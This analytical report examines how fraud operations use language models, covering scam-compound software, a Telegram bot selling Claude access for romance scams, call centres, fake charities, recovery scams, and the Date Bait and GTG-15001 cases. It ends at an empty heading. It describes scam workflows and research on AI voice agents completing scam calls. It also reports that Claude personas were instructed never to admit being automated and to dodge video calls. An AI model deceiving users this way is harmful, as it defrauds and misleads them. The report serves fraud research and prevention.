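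Huber showed translation software and an app called Editone, which writes replies after an operator has loaded a target's profile and an invented persona. Editone also has voice cloning. Another app keeps records on victims, tracks how far each fraud has progressed and sets a daily contact quota for workers, who face punishment if they miss it. These apps' functions are close to those of KT and SCRM Champion, which suggests that sellers have settled on the features compounds want. Huber said the tools do not automate the fraud but "help some poor person do the scamming" by producing the most effective responses. He has monitored criminal Telegram channels for years, so his description is a reason to be cautious about SCRM Champion's advertised automatic replies.

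Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a simpler product, a bot on the messaging app Telegram that offered several companies' models through a set of commands. The bot advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies and used other models to produce profile images. Users could ask for text suited to different stages of a romance scam and to targets in the United States, Japan or Korea. In one published exchange, a user asked the bot to compliment a potential victim.

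The bot had over 10,000 monthly users, some of whom may have been curious or wanted help with a real relationship. But its sellers marketed it specifically for romance scams, so their intentions are less in doubt than KT's. Its service messages and linked channels were mostly in Chinese. The slogan shows only what the sellers thought would attract buyers, and Anthropic gives no evidence that targets found Claude's messages more persuasive than another model's or a person's.

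### What changes when the model comes in a package

A scam operator can buy KT and give it to a newly arrived worker. The worker doesn't need to speak the target's language, know how to instruct a model or have an account with OpenAI or Google, and may not know which model they are using. Operators can therefore recruit from a wider pool than they could with ChatGPT alone. For example, they can assign the same targets to someone who speaks only Nepali and someone who speaks only Amharic.

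Providers also see less of what scam operators do when the operators reach a model through another company's software. OpenAI learned a lot about the Poipet network because its users relied on ChatGPT for tasks ranging from love letters to salary deductions. When a program such as SCRM Champion sends requests through an API, the provider's customer is the account holder, typically the company that built the program. Requests from scam compounds may be mixed with those from legitimate exporters, and many will be single sentences to translate. Resellers of model access are therefore hard to detect, since they may look like any other translation or customer-service business. Anthropic learned of the Telegram bot from an independent researcher's lead, even though the bot advertised Claude by name.

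Software that connects to many models is also harder to stop with a ban. A CloudSeven user who lost access to one provider could switch to another. Some of the models in CloudSeven's code, such as Llama and Qwen, are open-weight, so no provider could cut off an operator that ran them privately. Operators are more vulnerable to losing the seller. When 007TG closed, all its customers lost the service, and web pages that had advertised it began sending visitors to the Haiwang SCRM site, which the Chinese authorities controlled.

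### Features, customers and money

The evidence for what KT could do is much stronger than the evidence for its effect on victims. The investigators could run the software themselves and read part of its code, and a worker's account and records connect it to a real compound. They had no comparable information on whether targets trusted the messages more, stayed in the conversation longer or lost more money. Koorimannil's records show that the messages reached a very large number of people, but there is no figure for how many of the 50,000 paid. If his captors beat him for poor results, he fell short of their demands while using KT, but compounds set such high quotas that this is weak evidence of how well the software worked.

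Payment records are the closest thing to a measure of these tools' effect. TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, traced payments at AP's request and found that scammers who bought the tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) reports that wallet records from April 2024 to December 2025 link 007TG to at least four known scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. It notes that the evidence does not show how much of this was directly attributable to 007TG.

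The payments are good evidence that 007TG had criminal customers with money. They cannshow that the software made those customers rich, since richer networks may be more likely to buy it. They also do not separate the AI features from the bulk messaging and virtual phone numbers, and a network might have bought 007TG only for the messaging and phone numbers.

Di Girolamo also presents the tools alongside a rise in reported US fraud losses, from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024. Those totals cover fraud of every kind, and the period begins before ChatGPT existed, so they are weak evidence of the tools' effect. The sellers' records would be far more useful. SCRM Champion was designed to log conversations, follow each target from one worker to the next and track the emotional tone of the replies. If its databases survive, someone could match them with payments to see whether targets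 who received AI-written messages were more likely to pay.

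## Crypto scam call centres and AI on the telephone

A telephone investment fraud usually begins when the victim asks for a call. Call centres buy the contact details of people who have responded to an advert, whereas workers in the Southeast Asian compounds write to strangers and hope for an answer. Call centre workers can hold only one conversation at a time, and they cannot leave a victim waiting while they paste a question into ChatGPT. This makes language models harder to use in call centres, and there is much less evidence of their use there than in the compounds.

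### From an advert to a bank loan

Annika Gustafson, a retired Swedish journalist in her late sixties, needed expensive dental work when she saw a Facebook advert in October 2023. It looked like a news story about a television host who earned money in her sleep. Gustafson entered her contact details in a form, and a marketing firm passed them to A.K. Group, a company with three offices in Tbilisi, Georgia. Her case appears in *Scam empire*, an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), Swedish Television and some 30 other media partners, available on the European Press Prize's website. An anonymous source gave them internal files, screen recordings and over 20,000 hours of calls.

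The first caller persuaded her to pay about $250 to join "Golden Currencies", a fake trading platform. Minutes later she heard from "Anthony Adams", who called himself a senior financial adviser in Britain. When she asked about his accent, he said he came from Toulouse, but he was a Georgian in Tbilisi.

Adams had her install AnyDesk, a legitimate program for viewing or controlling another person's computer. He could then watch her screen while he told her where to click. After some small "profits", she paid $2,500 for a supposed deal in Tesla shares, and three days later the platform showed a balance of $6,288. Next he proposed bitcoin. She had no money left, so he filled in a loan application on her bank's website. After several more attempts, she got a loan of about €9,000 from a lender. He also coached her to say, if anyone questioned the payment, that nobody had helped her and that she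 was not sharing her screen.

When she tried to withdraw €74,000, she received a notice about suspected money laundering and a demand for another payment. She told Adams she was considering suicide. He told her to borrow from relatives, friends, neighbours or colleagues.

Call centres divide this work between "conversion" agents, who obtain the first deposit, and "retention" agents, who pose as advisers or account managers and obtain the rest. Qurium, a digital forensics group that worked on the leak, reports in *THE MILKING* that about one lead in 14 made a deposit. A marketing firm earned around $1,350 for each Swede who deposited, over five times the usual first deposit. The centre therefore lost money on a new Swedish client until a retention agent got more money from them, often over six months of calls.

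### What each worker brought in

A.K. Group's managers recorded $35.3 million from 6,179 clients between May 2022 and February 2025, or about $5,700 each. Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ* puts the staff at around 85 in April 2024, including the back office. The same leak covered a larger network with offices in Israel and several European countries. In April 2026, police raided call centres in Tirana, Albania. Eurojust (2026), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, estimates the damage there at over €50 million, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Busts Albanian Scam Call Centers in Major Online Fraud Case* reports an estimated 450 employees.

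| Operation | Takings | Period | Staff | Takings per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.K. Group | $35.3 million | May 2022 to February 2025 | 85 | $415,000, or about $147,000 a year |
| Israeli/European network | $247 million | January 2021 to December 2024 | 480 | $515,000, or about $129,000 a year |
| Tirana centres | over €50 million | unclear | 450 | over €111,000 in total |

The first two annual figures are close, although each is based on several years' takings and a staff count from a single moment. Both are before marketing fees and pay. The takings per caller were higher, since the staff counts include accountants and technicians. The Tirana figure is less comparable because it is based on estimated damage, whereas the other two come from the operators' own records.

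Those records are useful for checking less rigorous claims about how much call centres take. A.K. Group averaged about $34,000 a day across its three offices. Transparency International Georgia's *Georgian Dream and Scam Call Centers in Georgia* cites a whistleblower who said in 2022 that one active call centre took between $50,000 and $500,000 a day.

TechRepublic's *AI-Powered Crypto Scams Drive Record $17B Losses in 2025* (2026) repeats the Georgian figures, which it credits to the security company F-Secure. These figures don't measure what AI adds, because the original investigation describes people making the calls. The business model is also much older than ChatGPT. Qurium traces it to online currency trading in Cyprus and Israel in the mid-2000s, and A.K. Group's recorded takings begin six months before ChatGPT's release.

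Call-centre operators pay their workers, which gives them a reason to automate that compound bosses may lack. Some of A.K. Group's best performers earned over $20,000 in a month, in a country where the average income was around $750. The Tirana callers received about €800 a month plus a commission that rose with their success.

### AI inside the centres

The clearest evidence of AI in the Georgian centre is the photograph on a doctored British passport that reporters found on Adams' desktop. The face was AI-generated and available online. Qurium says the fake passports used pictures from the internet or from AI tools. This is direct evidence of the use of AI-made images, but not of language models.

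Staff themselves did much of the work that a language model might do. Junior callers followed a written script with a reply for any victim who gave their age: "Oh, your voice sounds much younger!" They typed up notes after calls, in one case recording that a 63-year-old Canadian owned a company, earned over C$150,000 a year and was impressed by the "Elon Musk platform". Managers could use such details to judge who was worth pursuing without automatic scoring.

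Many of the retention agents began the day on Investopedia, a financial education website, looking for things to pitch. ChatGPT would have been an obvious alternative, and heavy use of it should have been visible in the leak's roughly 20,000 screen recordings. But the reporters were mainly trying to identify victims, workers and owners, so they may not have noted every use of a chatbot. The files end in early 2025 and don't cover anything the centres have adopted since.

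Police accounts from 2026 describe similar workplaces. In Tirana, callers sat in teams of six to eight, divided by language, and officers seized 443 computers, almost one per employee. Neither Eurojust nor the European Commission's *International investigation supported by Europol and Eurojust dismantles online fraud criminal network* (2026) mentions AI. SC Media's *Ukraine shuts down 94 fraudulent call centers in nationwide crackdown* (2026) lists 1,794 workstations and 5,200 SIM cards among the items seized, and does not mention AI either. Police may have left out software that did not matter to the charges, but the number of computers suggests that these centres still needed many people.

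Other seizures are harder to interpret. DTT-NET's *Call-Centre crypto scam smashed* (2026) reports seven arrests and the seizure of over 100 servers in Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia that November. Such servers can host a language model, but also a fake trading platform or a telephone system. In January 2026, Thai forces in a Cambodian compound found a script for impersonating Australian police officers, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Revealed*. A model or a person could have written or translated the script, and the wording alone seldom shows which.

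The strongest claim that call centres use language models comes from Group-IB, a security company that monitors criminal forums. It says AI-powered scam call centres already use synthetic voices for opening messages, software to answer victims' first questions when they ring back, and models to coach callers. Its main example is an advert for a telephone system with a built-in language model. The seller says the model analyses a live conversation and suggests persuasive replies, and that the system can also alter the caller's voice and track performance. Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) puts the price of voice and coaching tools at $1,000 to $3,000.

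The advert does not identify a centre that used the product or show that it worked, and Group-IB sells protection against fraud. Still, the coaching tool would meet a need. In the centres Qurium studied, a senior colleague known as a "whisperer" listened to new retention agents' calls, watched the victim's screen and told the agent what to say, which the agent repeated word for word. A model that did this well could save the most skilled staff time and make recruits useful sooner.

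That advert is also the closest evidence here of automatic call summaries or lead scoring. There is even less evidence of models being used to translate calls, and the fact that the Tirana centres had language teams suggests that operators there still preferred to hire people who spoke the languages.

In ChannelNews' *AI Fuels Global Scam Call Centres As Aussie Start-Up Fights Back*, Interpol officials say criminals are using language models and voice cloning to replace crude scripts. This claim is about actual use, but it covers Southeast Asian scam centres in general and includes written messages and online profiles. INTERPOL (2026) says that "agentic AI" systems, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, can plan and execute complete fraud campaigns, but this does not establish that a call centre has used them to do so.

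### Whose voice is worth cloning

Voice cloning copies a particular person's voice, usually from a recording. According to Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026), Greek police say a gang used it to imitate victims' relatives. They estimate the gang's illegal gains at over €1 million. The police describe actual use, but not in investment fraud.

A fake financial adviser has little need of a cloned voice. Gustafson had never met Anthony Adams, so any confident voice would do. Cloning would be more useful for a celebrity advert or a call from a supposed friend who recommends the investment. Software that changed his accent might have been more useful to Adams, since his accent made Gustafson question his story.

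### Software that makes the call

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) showed that software could carry out short scam calls by itself. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a voice and tools for using websites, and played the victims themselves. The agents tried to take over bank and cryptocurrency accounts, steal login details and obtain gift cards. They succeeded in 36 percent of attempts overall, with rates from 20 to 60 percent depending on the scam. A bank transfer took 26 actions, and the complex scams took up to about three minutes. Each successful scam cost under $0.75 on average.

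Some attempts failed because the agent wrote down a username or password incorrectly. The success rate is therefore better evidence of whether the software could complete the steps than of whether it could persuade a suspicious stranger.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested persuasion more directly. In vishing, or phishing by telephone, a caller tricks someone into giving away sensitive information. The study's automated caller, ViKing, succeeded in 124 of 240 attempts (52 percent). The researchers estimated that each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending largely on how aware the person was of the danger.

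Badhe's *ScamAgents* (2025) added planning and memory, so that an agent could pursue a scam over several turns of a conversation. Its calls were simulated, so it tests what a model will produce but doesn't measure how many people would pay. The 2024 figures are now old. Newer models should make fewer mistakes and cost less to run, although some may refuse more requests.

The larger gap in the evidence is that neither of the 2024 experiments tested anything like the work of a retention agent. Adams called Gustafson dozens of times over several months, remembered her plans, watched her screen and helped her borrow money. The experiments were closer to the work of a conversion agent, who makes a short scripted call, but automating that call would not remove the $1,350 fee for a Swedish depositor. An operator would probably save more by automating retention, where commissions are high, but the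 evidence for automation is weakest there. Group-IB says people still handle the critical stages.

### Why calls leave fewer traces

A caller who speaks the victim's language and talks without a script sends nothing to a model provider, unlike a compound worker who pastes messages into ChatGPT. Even if the caller uses ChatGPT to prepare a pitch, OpenAI may see only an ordinary question about Tesla shares.

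A fully automated call would leave more evidence, but that evidence might be split among several companies. One service can turn the victim's speech into text, a language model can write the answer, and another service can speak it. In ViKing, the voice company ElevenLabs accounted for about 72 percent of the cost of a call. A voice company may be as well placed to notice a fraud as the language model's provider. Group-IB finds that sellers of criminal chatbots prefer to host their models privately, which makes them harder to track.

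The most useful outside records may belong to the call centre's phone provider. A.K. Group paid at least $150,000 to Squaretalk, an internet calling provider, according to iFact's *The Return of the Scammers*. Squaretalk's system still showed 14 of the group's agents active in late March 2025, weeks after the investigation appeared, with at least 184 calls. Squaretalk said it was cooperating with police and could not cancel the accounts during their investigations. Call records can show who called whom and when, but not whether a model suggested the words.

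Nobody has shown that AI did much to help A.K. Group survive, either. JAMnews' *Georgian scam call centres* reports that prosecutors had charged 11 people and a court had frozen assets, yet journalists watched people linked to the group at another Tbilisi office for six months. OCCRP's *Protected Fraud* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Georgian court sentenced a relative of the country's former security chief to 12 years in prison for channelling bribes and laundering money for a network of fraudulent call centres.

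The centres' computers may provide better evidence of how they used AI. Managers recorded calls and screens to monitor their staff, so seized drives could show a coaching program in use and what the caller said next. Investigators in Tirana have hard drives and video recorders awaiting forensic examination.

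## Fake donation drives, crypto giveaways and recovery services

Some frauds can succeed without weeks of chat or months of phone calls. Someone may send money to a fake charity after reading one post, or buy a worthless cryptocurrency because a popular account recommends it. A recovery scam, which charges earlier fraud victims a fee for getting their money back, takes more conversation, but its targets already have a strong reason to answer. Investment fraudsters may run any of these as a sideline. After the Poipet case, OpenAI observed that organised criminal groups rarely keep to one type of scam. A language model saves less labour when a fraud involves less conversation, and its most obvious use is then to write the text that the public sees.

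### How a fake appeal works

The operator of a fake donation drive asks for money for a cause such as an earthquake, a war or an injured animal. The operator invents a charity or a victim, or uses the name of a real organisation, and provides a cryptocurrency wallet address, a PayPal account or a crowdfunding page for payment.

In *Pirates of Charity*, Acharya, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) studied donation appeals on X, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Telegram. Between March and May 2024 they collected over three million posts from 151,966 accounts, using keywords for causes such as cancer, hunger and Ukraine. They kept 832 accounts that asked for donations and gave a link, email address or phone number that fraud-detection services had flagged.

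The most common tactic was urgency, used by 185 accounts that pressed people to give before a deadline, such as the end of a donation week. The researchers also found 125 accounts that claimed to rescue animals and 87 that claimed to help after disasters. About 29 percent of the accounts used an organisation's logo as their profile picture. Half of those on X dated from 2011 or earlier, and the researchers suspect that the scammers acquired them from other people.

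Of the 142 wallet addresses the researchers checked, 31 were invalid. They suspect this was deliberate, because a donor whose payment fails may write to ask for help, which gives the scammer a private conversation with someone willing to pay.

How much these accounts took is unclear. The wallets had received about $247 million, but $241 million of that went to one wallet. Excluding the two largest, the other 94 wallets with incoming payments had received about $3.1 million, and the researchers could not confirm that all of it came from fraud. On 37 active crowdfunding pages, 3,696 people had given $252,620, or about $68 each. Some of the 832 accounts may have been harmless, because a flagged link does not prove fraud. Of 100 flagged links the researchers opened, 47 no longer worked and 24 led to pages that asked for donations.

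### Who or what wrote the appeal

A language model could write nearly all the text in such a campaign, including the charity's mission statement, posts, updates from a disaster area and thank-you messages to donors. It could also write a different version for each account, which would make the posts harder to catch. On Instagram, 79 percent of the posts that Acharya and colleagues collected from scam accounts were duplicates, which a platform can easily find by searching for repeated text. But at $68 a donor, a fake charity needs to reach many people, and a model cannot supply a 13-year-old account or its followers.

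Acharya and colleagues mention AI tools as one reason that scammers increasingly abuse social media, but they do not measure this. They used language models for their own analysis, with GPT-4o picking out posts about donations and Llama 3 sorting the comments under videos.

Neither OpenAI's February 2026 report nor its July report on the Poipet network describes fake donation drives. That absence is weak evidence that scammers don't use ChatGPT for them, because a request to write an earthquake appeal can look as innocent as a request for a translation. An operator who needs one good appeal also leaves far fewer traces than a worker who translates messages all day.

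Complaints to the FBI provide a little more evidence. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 662 complaints about charity fraud received by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with losses of $7.9 million. Only 19 of them, with losses of about $531,000, mentioned AI.

The FBI labels any complaint that mentions AI as AI-related. Those 19 people may have seen a generated photograph, heard a cloned voice or only suspected that AI was involved, and the figures do not separate text from images. The true number of cases could also be much higher, because donors usually cannot tell whether AI wrote an appeal.

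The total of 662 is probably far too low as well. A donor expects nothing back and may never learn that the charity did not exist, whereas someone who invests in a fake platform discovers the fraud when they try to withdraw their money. The people who complain have lost about $12,000 on average, so they are not typical of donors who give $68. Some fake charities presumably use language models, since the text is so easy to produce, but neither the complaint figures nor OpenAI's case studies identify a particular appeal that a model wrote.

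### An invented influencer and a token called ORAMAMA

The evidence of AI use is firmer for a token promotion from early 2026, though it concerns the promoter's identity more than the text. In a "pump-and-dump", promoters hold a cheap token, talk up its price and sell to the people they persuaded to buy. Fake giveaways target a similar audience but promise free cryptocurrency, typically to anyone who first sends some or connects a wallet.

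*AI-Generated Fake Personas Drive Viral Crypto Scams on X*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says that a network of over ten accounts used AI-generated personas and deepfakes to run crypto scams, made six-figure profits and caused "widespread financial harm". The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated. The information came from ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces cryptocurrency payments and published his findings on X on 23 March 2026.

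According to ZachXBT's post, which Live Bitcoin News reproduced, the network's operators bought accounts that already had followers, posted alarming content several times a day and reposted it from related accounts. They then promoted fake giveaways or scam tokens. FinanceFeeds' *Crypto Fraud Ring Exploited War Fears on X, Says ZachXBT* adds that they took advantage of public attention to the conflict between the United States and Iran. One account, @wanglaurentceo, used AI to create what ZachXBT described as an Asian version of Mario Nawfal, a prominent commentator on X.

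Ten accounts promoted a token called ORAMAMA on 22 February and never mentioned it again, according to BeInCrypto's *If Meme Coin Scammers Can Do This*. ZachXBT estimated the profit at six figures. Soon after he published his findings, 11 accounts blocked him at the same time, which suggests one operator controlled them all.

The persona is the only use of AI that he tied to a named account. A language model may also have written the war posts, since the network needed several a day for each account, but this is an assumption. BeInCrypto's report does not mention the deepfakes in the OECD summary. The operators had also bought much of their audience, and people with larger accounts spread the posts further by replying without knowing what the posts were. A real person's stolen photographs might have worked almost as well as the invented influencer. There is no count of the people who bought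 the token.

### Why fraudsters return to earlier victims

The targets of a recovery scam already want urgently to get back the money they have lost. Many last saw it as a large balance on a fake platform, and they may find it easier to believe that the money is stuck somewhere than that it is gone. In an August 2025 warning about fictitious law firms, the FBI said that scammers exploit this emotional state and victims' financial need, and that they target the elderly in particular. Earlier victims have also shown that they can raise money and send cryptocurrency. Fraudsters call targeting victims again "reloading", according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

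Some of the supposed lawyers know the exact amounts and dates of the victim's earlier transfers and the name of the company that received them. The FBI does not explain how they get this information. The simplest explanation is that the original scammers kept their records and then reused or sold them. But a victim may think that a lawyer who knows these details has read an official file.

A case in the FBI's July 2026 warning also suggests that the original scammers were involved. A victim who had begun to suspect fraud told the scammers they would be reported to the FBI. Someone posing as an FBI agent later contacted the victim on Facebook Messenger and sent a link for updating the report.

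Other scammers seek out their victims. The FBI (2025) described scammers who used fake female profiles to join online groups for fraud victims, where they claimed to have been defrauded themselves. They recommended contacting "Jaime Quin" on Telegram, supposedly the "Chief Director" of IC3. He claimed to have already recovered the victim's money and used this claim to get access to their financial information. The FBI received over 100 reports of IC3 impersonation between December 2023 and February 2025.

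Imitation complaint websites get fraud victims to identify themselves to scammers. One site in the July 2026 warning asked for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss, enough information for a scammer to decide whom to call first. An AI-generated video of a senior FBI leader encouraged people to use the site. The FBI does not say whether a language model wrote any of the text.

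### The six law firms of "False Witness"

OpenAI's report on an operation it named "False Witness" gives much clearer evidence that scammers used a language model. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely based in Cambodia, whose users ran a recovery scam through at least six fake law firms.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write promotional material, some of which appeared in online adverts and social media posts. The law firms' websites listed invented lawyers, and the same "attorney" sometimes appeared at several firms. The lawyers' photographs appeared to come either from real people's social media accounts or from an image generator. The firms had no visible record of state bar licences, and some gave street addresses that do not appear to exist. Another website imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and its "file a complaint"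 button led to a Telegram account.

In private messages, the "lawyers" claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised their work. That court tries people for crimes such as genocide and war crimes and does not supervise American law firms. The "lawyers" also promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all of the victim's money.

The scammers then asked for a 15 percent "service fee" before they would release the supposedly recovered funds. Someone who had lost $50,000 would have to pay $7,500. The demand appears to fit the earlier promise because the victim believes the recovery has already succeeded. It works much like the fake tax on an investment platform. The scammers also asked for consultation fees and deposits to activate an account, and told victims to pay in cryptocurrency and send screenshots of the confirmations.

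As in most of the compound cases, the workers mainly used ChatGPT for translation. They asked for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. Fluent English may matter more here than in a romance scam, where a foreign persona can explain awkward English. Operators of some accounts also used OpenAI's models to produce attorney registration records, a New York State Bar Association membership card and confidentiality agreements. The agreements may have been the most useful, since they discouraged victims from seeking advice elsewhere.

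The forged cards show a weakness in the FBI's August 2025 advice, which suggests asking a supposed lawyer for video verification, documents or a photo of their licence. A scammer who uses a model to forge such cards, as the Poipet network did to forge passports, can send one within minutes. Video is no longer a reliable test either, since the FBI now warns that scammers generate video for live calls. Some of the scammers impersonated real attorneys, so victims would do better to look up the lawyer in the state's register and use the contact details listed there.

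The method did not depend on ChatGPT. In a June 2024 warning, the FBI reported that victims had lost over $9.9 million to fictitious law firms between February 2023 and February 2024, so the fraud was established early in ChatGPT's history. Skilled forgers could also already make a convincing card. The model probably helped most by letting workers with little English or legal knowledge sound like American lawyers.

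OpenAI is the only source for this network's use of ChatGPT. It cites the FBI's August 2025 warning as an alert about the same scam, but that warning describes the general scheme and does not mention any AI tool. Based on the scammers' messages, OpenAI thinks individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars, but it could not verify those losses and gives no total.

### Why the national total is misleading

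For recovery scams as a whole, the FBI recorded 10,516 complaints in 2025 from people who had lost cryptocurrency, with losses of $1.4 billion. The FBI says in a footnote that these losses may include money victims lost in the earlier fraud, before they contacted a recovery service. ASIS's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* repeats the figure without this qualification.

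The average of about $133,000 per complaint supports this reading. It is more than twice the $62,604 average for all cryptocurrency complaints, although a recovery fee should normally be much smaller than the original loss. If every complaint included the original loss plus a 15 percent recovery fee, only about $180 million of the $1.4 billion would be new losses. The real share is unknown because some victims pay several fees and others may have reported only the second fraud.

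The increase from $9.9 million to $1.4 billion does not measure growth, because the earlier figure covers only fictitious law firms and the later one covers recovery scams of every kind. The FBI also does not say how many of the 10,516 complaints mentioned AI, so these figures cannot show whether scammers who use language models take more from each victim.

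## Two operations in which models held the conversation

In most of the cases above, a worker read the target's messages and sent the replies, even when ChatGPT had written them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each documented an operation in which software answered targets directly. OpenAI reported the first, which it named "Date Bait", in February 2026. It combined a romance scam with a task scam and targeted Indonesian men. Anthropic reported the second, a network of dating apps it labeled GTG-15001 (GTG stands for "generative threat group"), in September 2026. The apps charged users, mainly in the United States, to exchange messages with people, most of whom were fictitious.

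Both operations used a model for some of the work that most staff in a scam compound do. Although neither sold fake investments, they help show how much of an investment fraud a model could take over.

### From an advert to a chatbot

A man targeted by Date Bait first saw a paid social media advert for "Klub Romantis", supposedly a high-end dating and escort service. The scammers had used ChatGPT to write the text and make the logo. They aimed the adverts at men interested in luxury, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining".

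The link in the advert opened a chat with a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. It asked the man to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a promotional code and a tracking link. The tracking link would have let the scammers see which adverts were bringing people in, as it would for a legitimate business.

This first chat is the part of the fraud that most clearly ran without a human operator, and it was easy to automate. The man had already shown interest by clicking, and the chatbot only had to keep him amused while he picked from a menu. If an odd reply drove him away, the scammers lost only what they had paid for the click.

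On Telegram, the receptionist's messages became more romantic and then sexually explicit. Some came from workers using ChatGPT and others from software connected to a model through an API, but OpenAI does not say how many of each there were. The network tracked the performance of a department called "Reception Team", which suggests that people still did a fair amount of the receptionist's work.

The receptionist then invited the man to join an online dating platform called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". The platform showed him profiles of "available girls" and a feed of AI-written announcements congratulating other clients on completing "missions", unlocking bonuses and winning prizes. These clients were invented and served the same purpose as the fake investors in the Cambodian WhatsApp group.

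### The mentor and the "kill"

Once the man trusted the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete a series of missions. He might have to buy a "VIP card", support a "chosen girl" in a competition or pay a hotel deposit. Each mission cost more than the last, and he paid by bank transfer or digital wallet.

The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". To get it, they invented fees such as a "verification deposit" or a "compensation settlement". In one letter, they told a victim to pay Rp 20,500,000 to correct a data-processing error in the LoveCode system, after which he would receive a "35% bonus" of Rp 39,860,000. OpenAI converts the payment to $12,000, but this looks like a misplaced decimal. At about 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, the payment comes to roughly $1,200. The bonus was almost twice the payment,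 so the 35 percent was presumably calculated on a larger balance that the platform claimed he had.

When a victim had sent as much as the scammers thought he could, they blocked him on Telegram and marked the case as closed.

The scammers estimated a "kill value" for each target, the amount to aim for in the final demand. They then had ChatGPT produce daily reports listing each victim's status, assigned staff and kill value in rupiah. OpenAI does not explain how the scammers arrived at these figures. Kill values go further than the screening questions that workers in other compounds asked, because a supervisor can use them to compare two victims and assign the richer one to a better mentor.

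Besides the Reception Team, the reports covered "Lead Generation", which presumably ran the adverts, and a "Supervisor Team". The operation also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse the accounts, and get advice on updating the fake dating site and connecting software to OpenAI's API. At least some of the people building the automation therefore seem to have needed a chatbot's help. Some users identified themselves as scam workers in Cambodia, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

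### Small sums from many men

OpenAI thinks Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these claims.

The claims are at least consistent with each other. If "thousands" means $2,000 to $9,000 a day and "hundreds" means 200 to 900 victims a month, the average victim lost between about $70 and $1,350. A final demand of $1,200 is near the top of that range, while one payment of $12,000 would have exceeded a day's takings. Either way, Date Bait took far less from each person than romance baiting often does. An operator who expects a few hundred dollars from a target cannot afford to pay a worker to court that person for months, and so has a good reason to use a chatbot for the early conversation.

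Targeted adverts brought the men to the chatbot, and OpenAI thinks these adverts were a key reason that people engaged with the scam. The same adverts could have led to a human receptionist or a simple menu without a language model, and it is unknown how many men would then have gone on to Telegram.

### The dating apps

An app studio in China ran GTG-15001. It used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, including ROMI, LUMA and KIRA, and designed them to hide some features from app-store reviewers. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles in a user's feed were personas run by Claude. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio had recruited. Users could not tell which were which.

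Each match and message used part of a user's allowance, and users bought more with in-app coins. This was paid-messaging fraud, in which the studio made money from the conversation and did not need to persuade anyone to invest.

The personas answered users without a person approving each reply, unlike the 2025 Telegram bot, which wrote messages for other scammers to send. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that a persona was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Other parts of the system faked likes and profile visitors.

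The system also tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic does not say what the studio did with this information. An obvious use would be to show those users more of the real people.

Claude handled most of the conversation, but the studio used other companies' models for separate tasks. A small model suggested replies for the hired people, scored faces for attractiveness, and screened photos and voice recordings. An image-editing model made the personas' pictures.

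### What the hired people did

The studio hired people to do what its software could not do convincingly, mainly appearing on live video and following users back on social media. It recruited them by invitation and paid them for each message, video call and follow. They could withdraw their earnings after reaching a low threshold.

These workers hardly had to write, because the small model offered three possible replies to each user message and the worker tapped one. The worker's choice took priority over any automatic reply Claude was about to send, which implies that Claude could also reply on a worker's behalf. A user might therefore have seen a real woman on a video call and then gone back to chatting with a model that used her name.

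虎嗅网's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the case, describes the hired people as verification points behind a large number of AI identities, who step in when a user is most likely to become suspicious. That may overstate how closely the workers and the AI personas were connected. Anthropic describes the workers as separate profiles in the same feed, and reports that the Claude personas were instructed to avoid video calls rather than pass them to a colleague. By that account, the workers made the app as a whole more credible, because a user who had spoken to one real person on video had less reason to doubt the next match, who always had an excuse not to call.

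The arrangement depended on what the studio had available and does not show a general limit of AI. Scammers can already fake live video, but the studio may have found paying people by the call cheaper or more reliable, especially since it needed them only occasionally.

Older paid-messaging sites seem to have divided the work in a similar way without a language model. ICIJ (2026), a consortium of investigative journalists, interviewed women who had paid to exchange messages on sites run by Social Discovery Group, including AmoLatina and Dating.com. One of them, Maria from Cyprus, wrote to "Dan, 45" for nearly two years, but he never agreed to a live video call. When she questioned whether he was genuine, AmoLatina sent her a recorded video of him sitting on a bench. GTG-15001 also had recorded "video" ready for when no real person was free.

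A Colombian model told ICIJ that a photographer had paid her for pictures to use on dating platforms, and that other people handled the conversations. If a man asked for proof that a woman was real, she said, the recruiters asked the model for a new photo. In both arrangements, a real person shows their face when someone asks to see it, while another person or a language model handles the chat.

Social Discovery Group denies employing models or chat operators and says it bans profiles run by third parties. It acknowledges using marketing partners who recruit people to join for free and help them with translation and their profiles.

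Parts of this business were also using software before the case of the 20 apps came to light. ICIJ cites a report by the Russian news outlet Verstka that operators at Web Flex, a company in Georgia, could choose from up to 300 profiles at a time and used AI extensively to make photos, videos and voice messages. Dating.com denied working with such companies. A separate product, ChatOS, offered chat operators canned phrases and an "autopilot" that would chat while they were offline. GTG-15001 is therefore better seen as an expansion of an existing trade than as a new kind of fraud.

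### How many people 2.36 million messages would take

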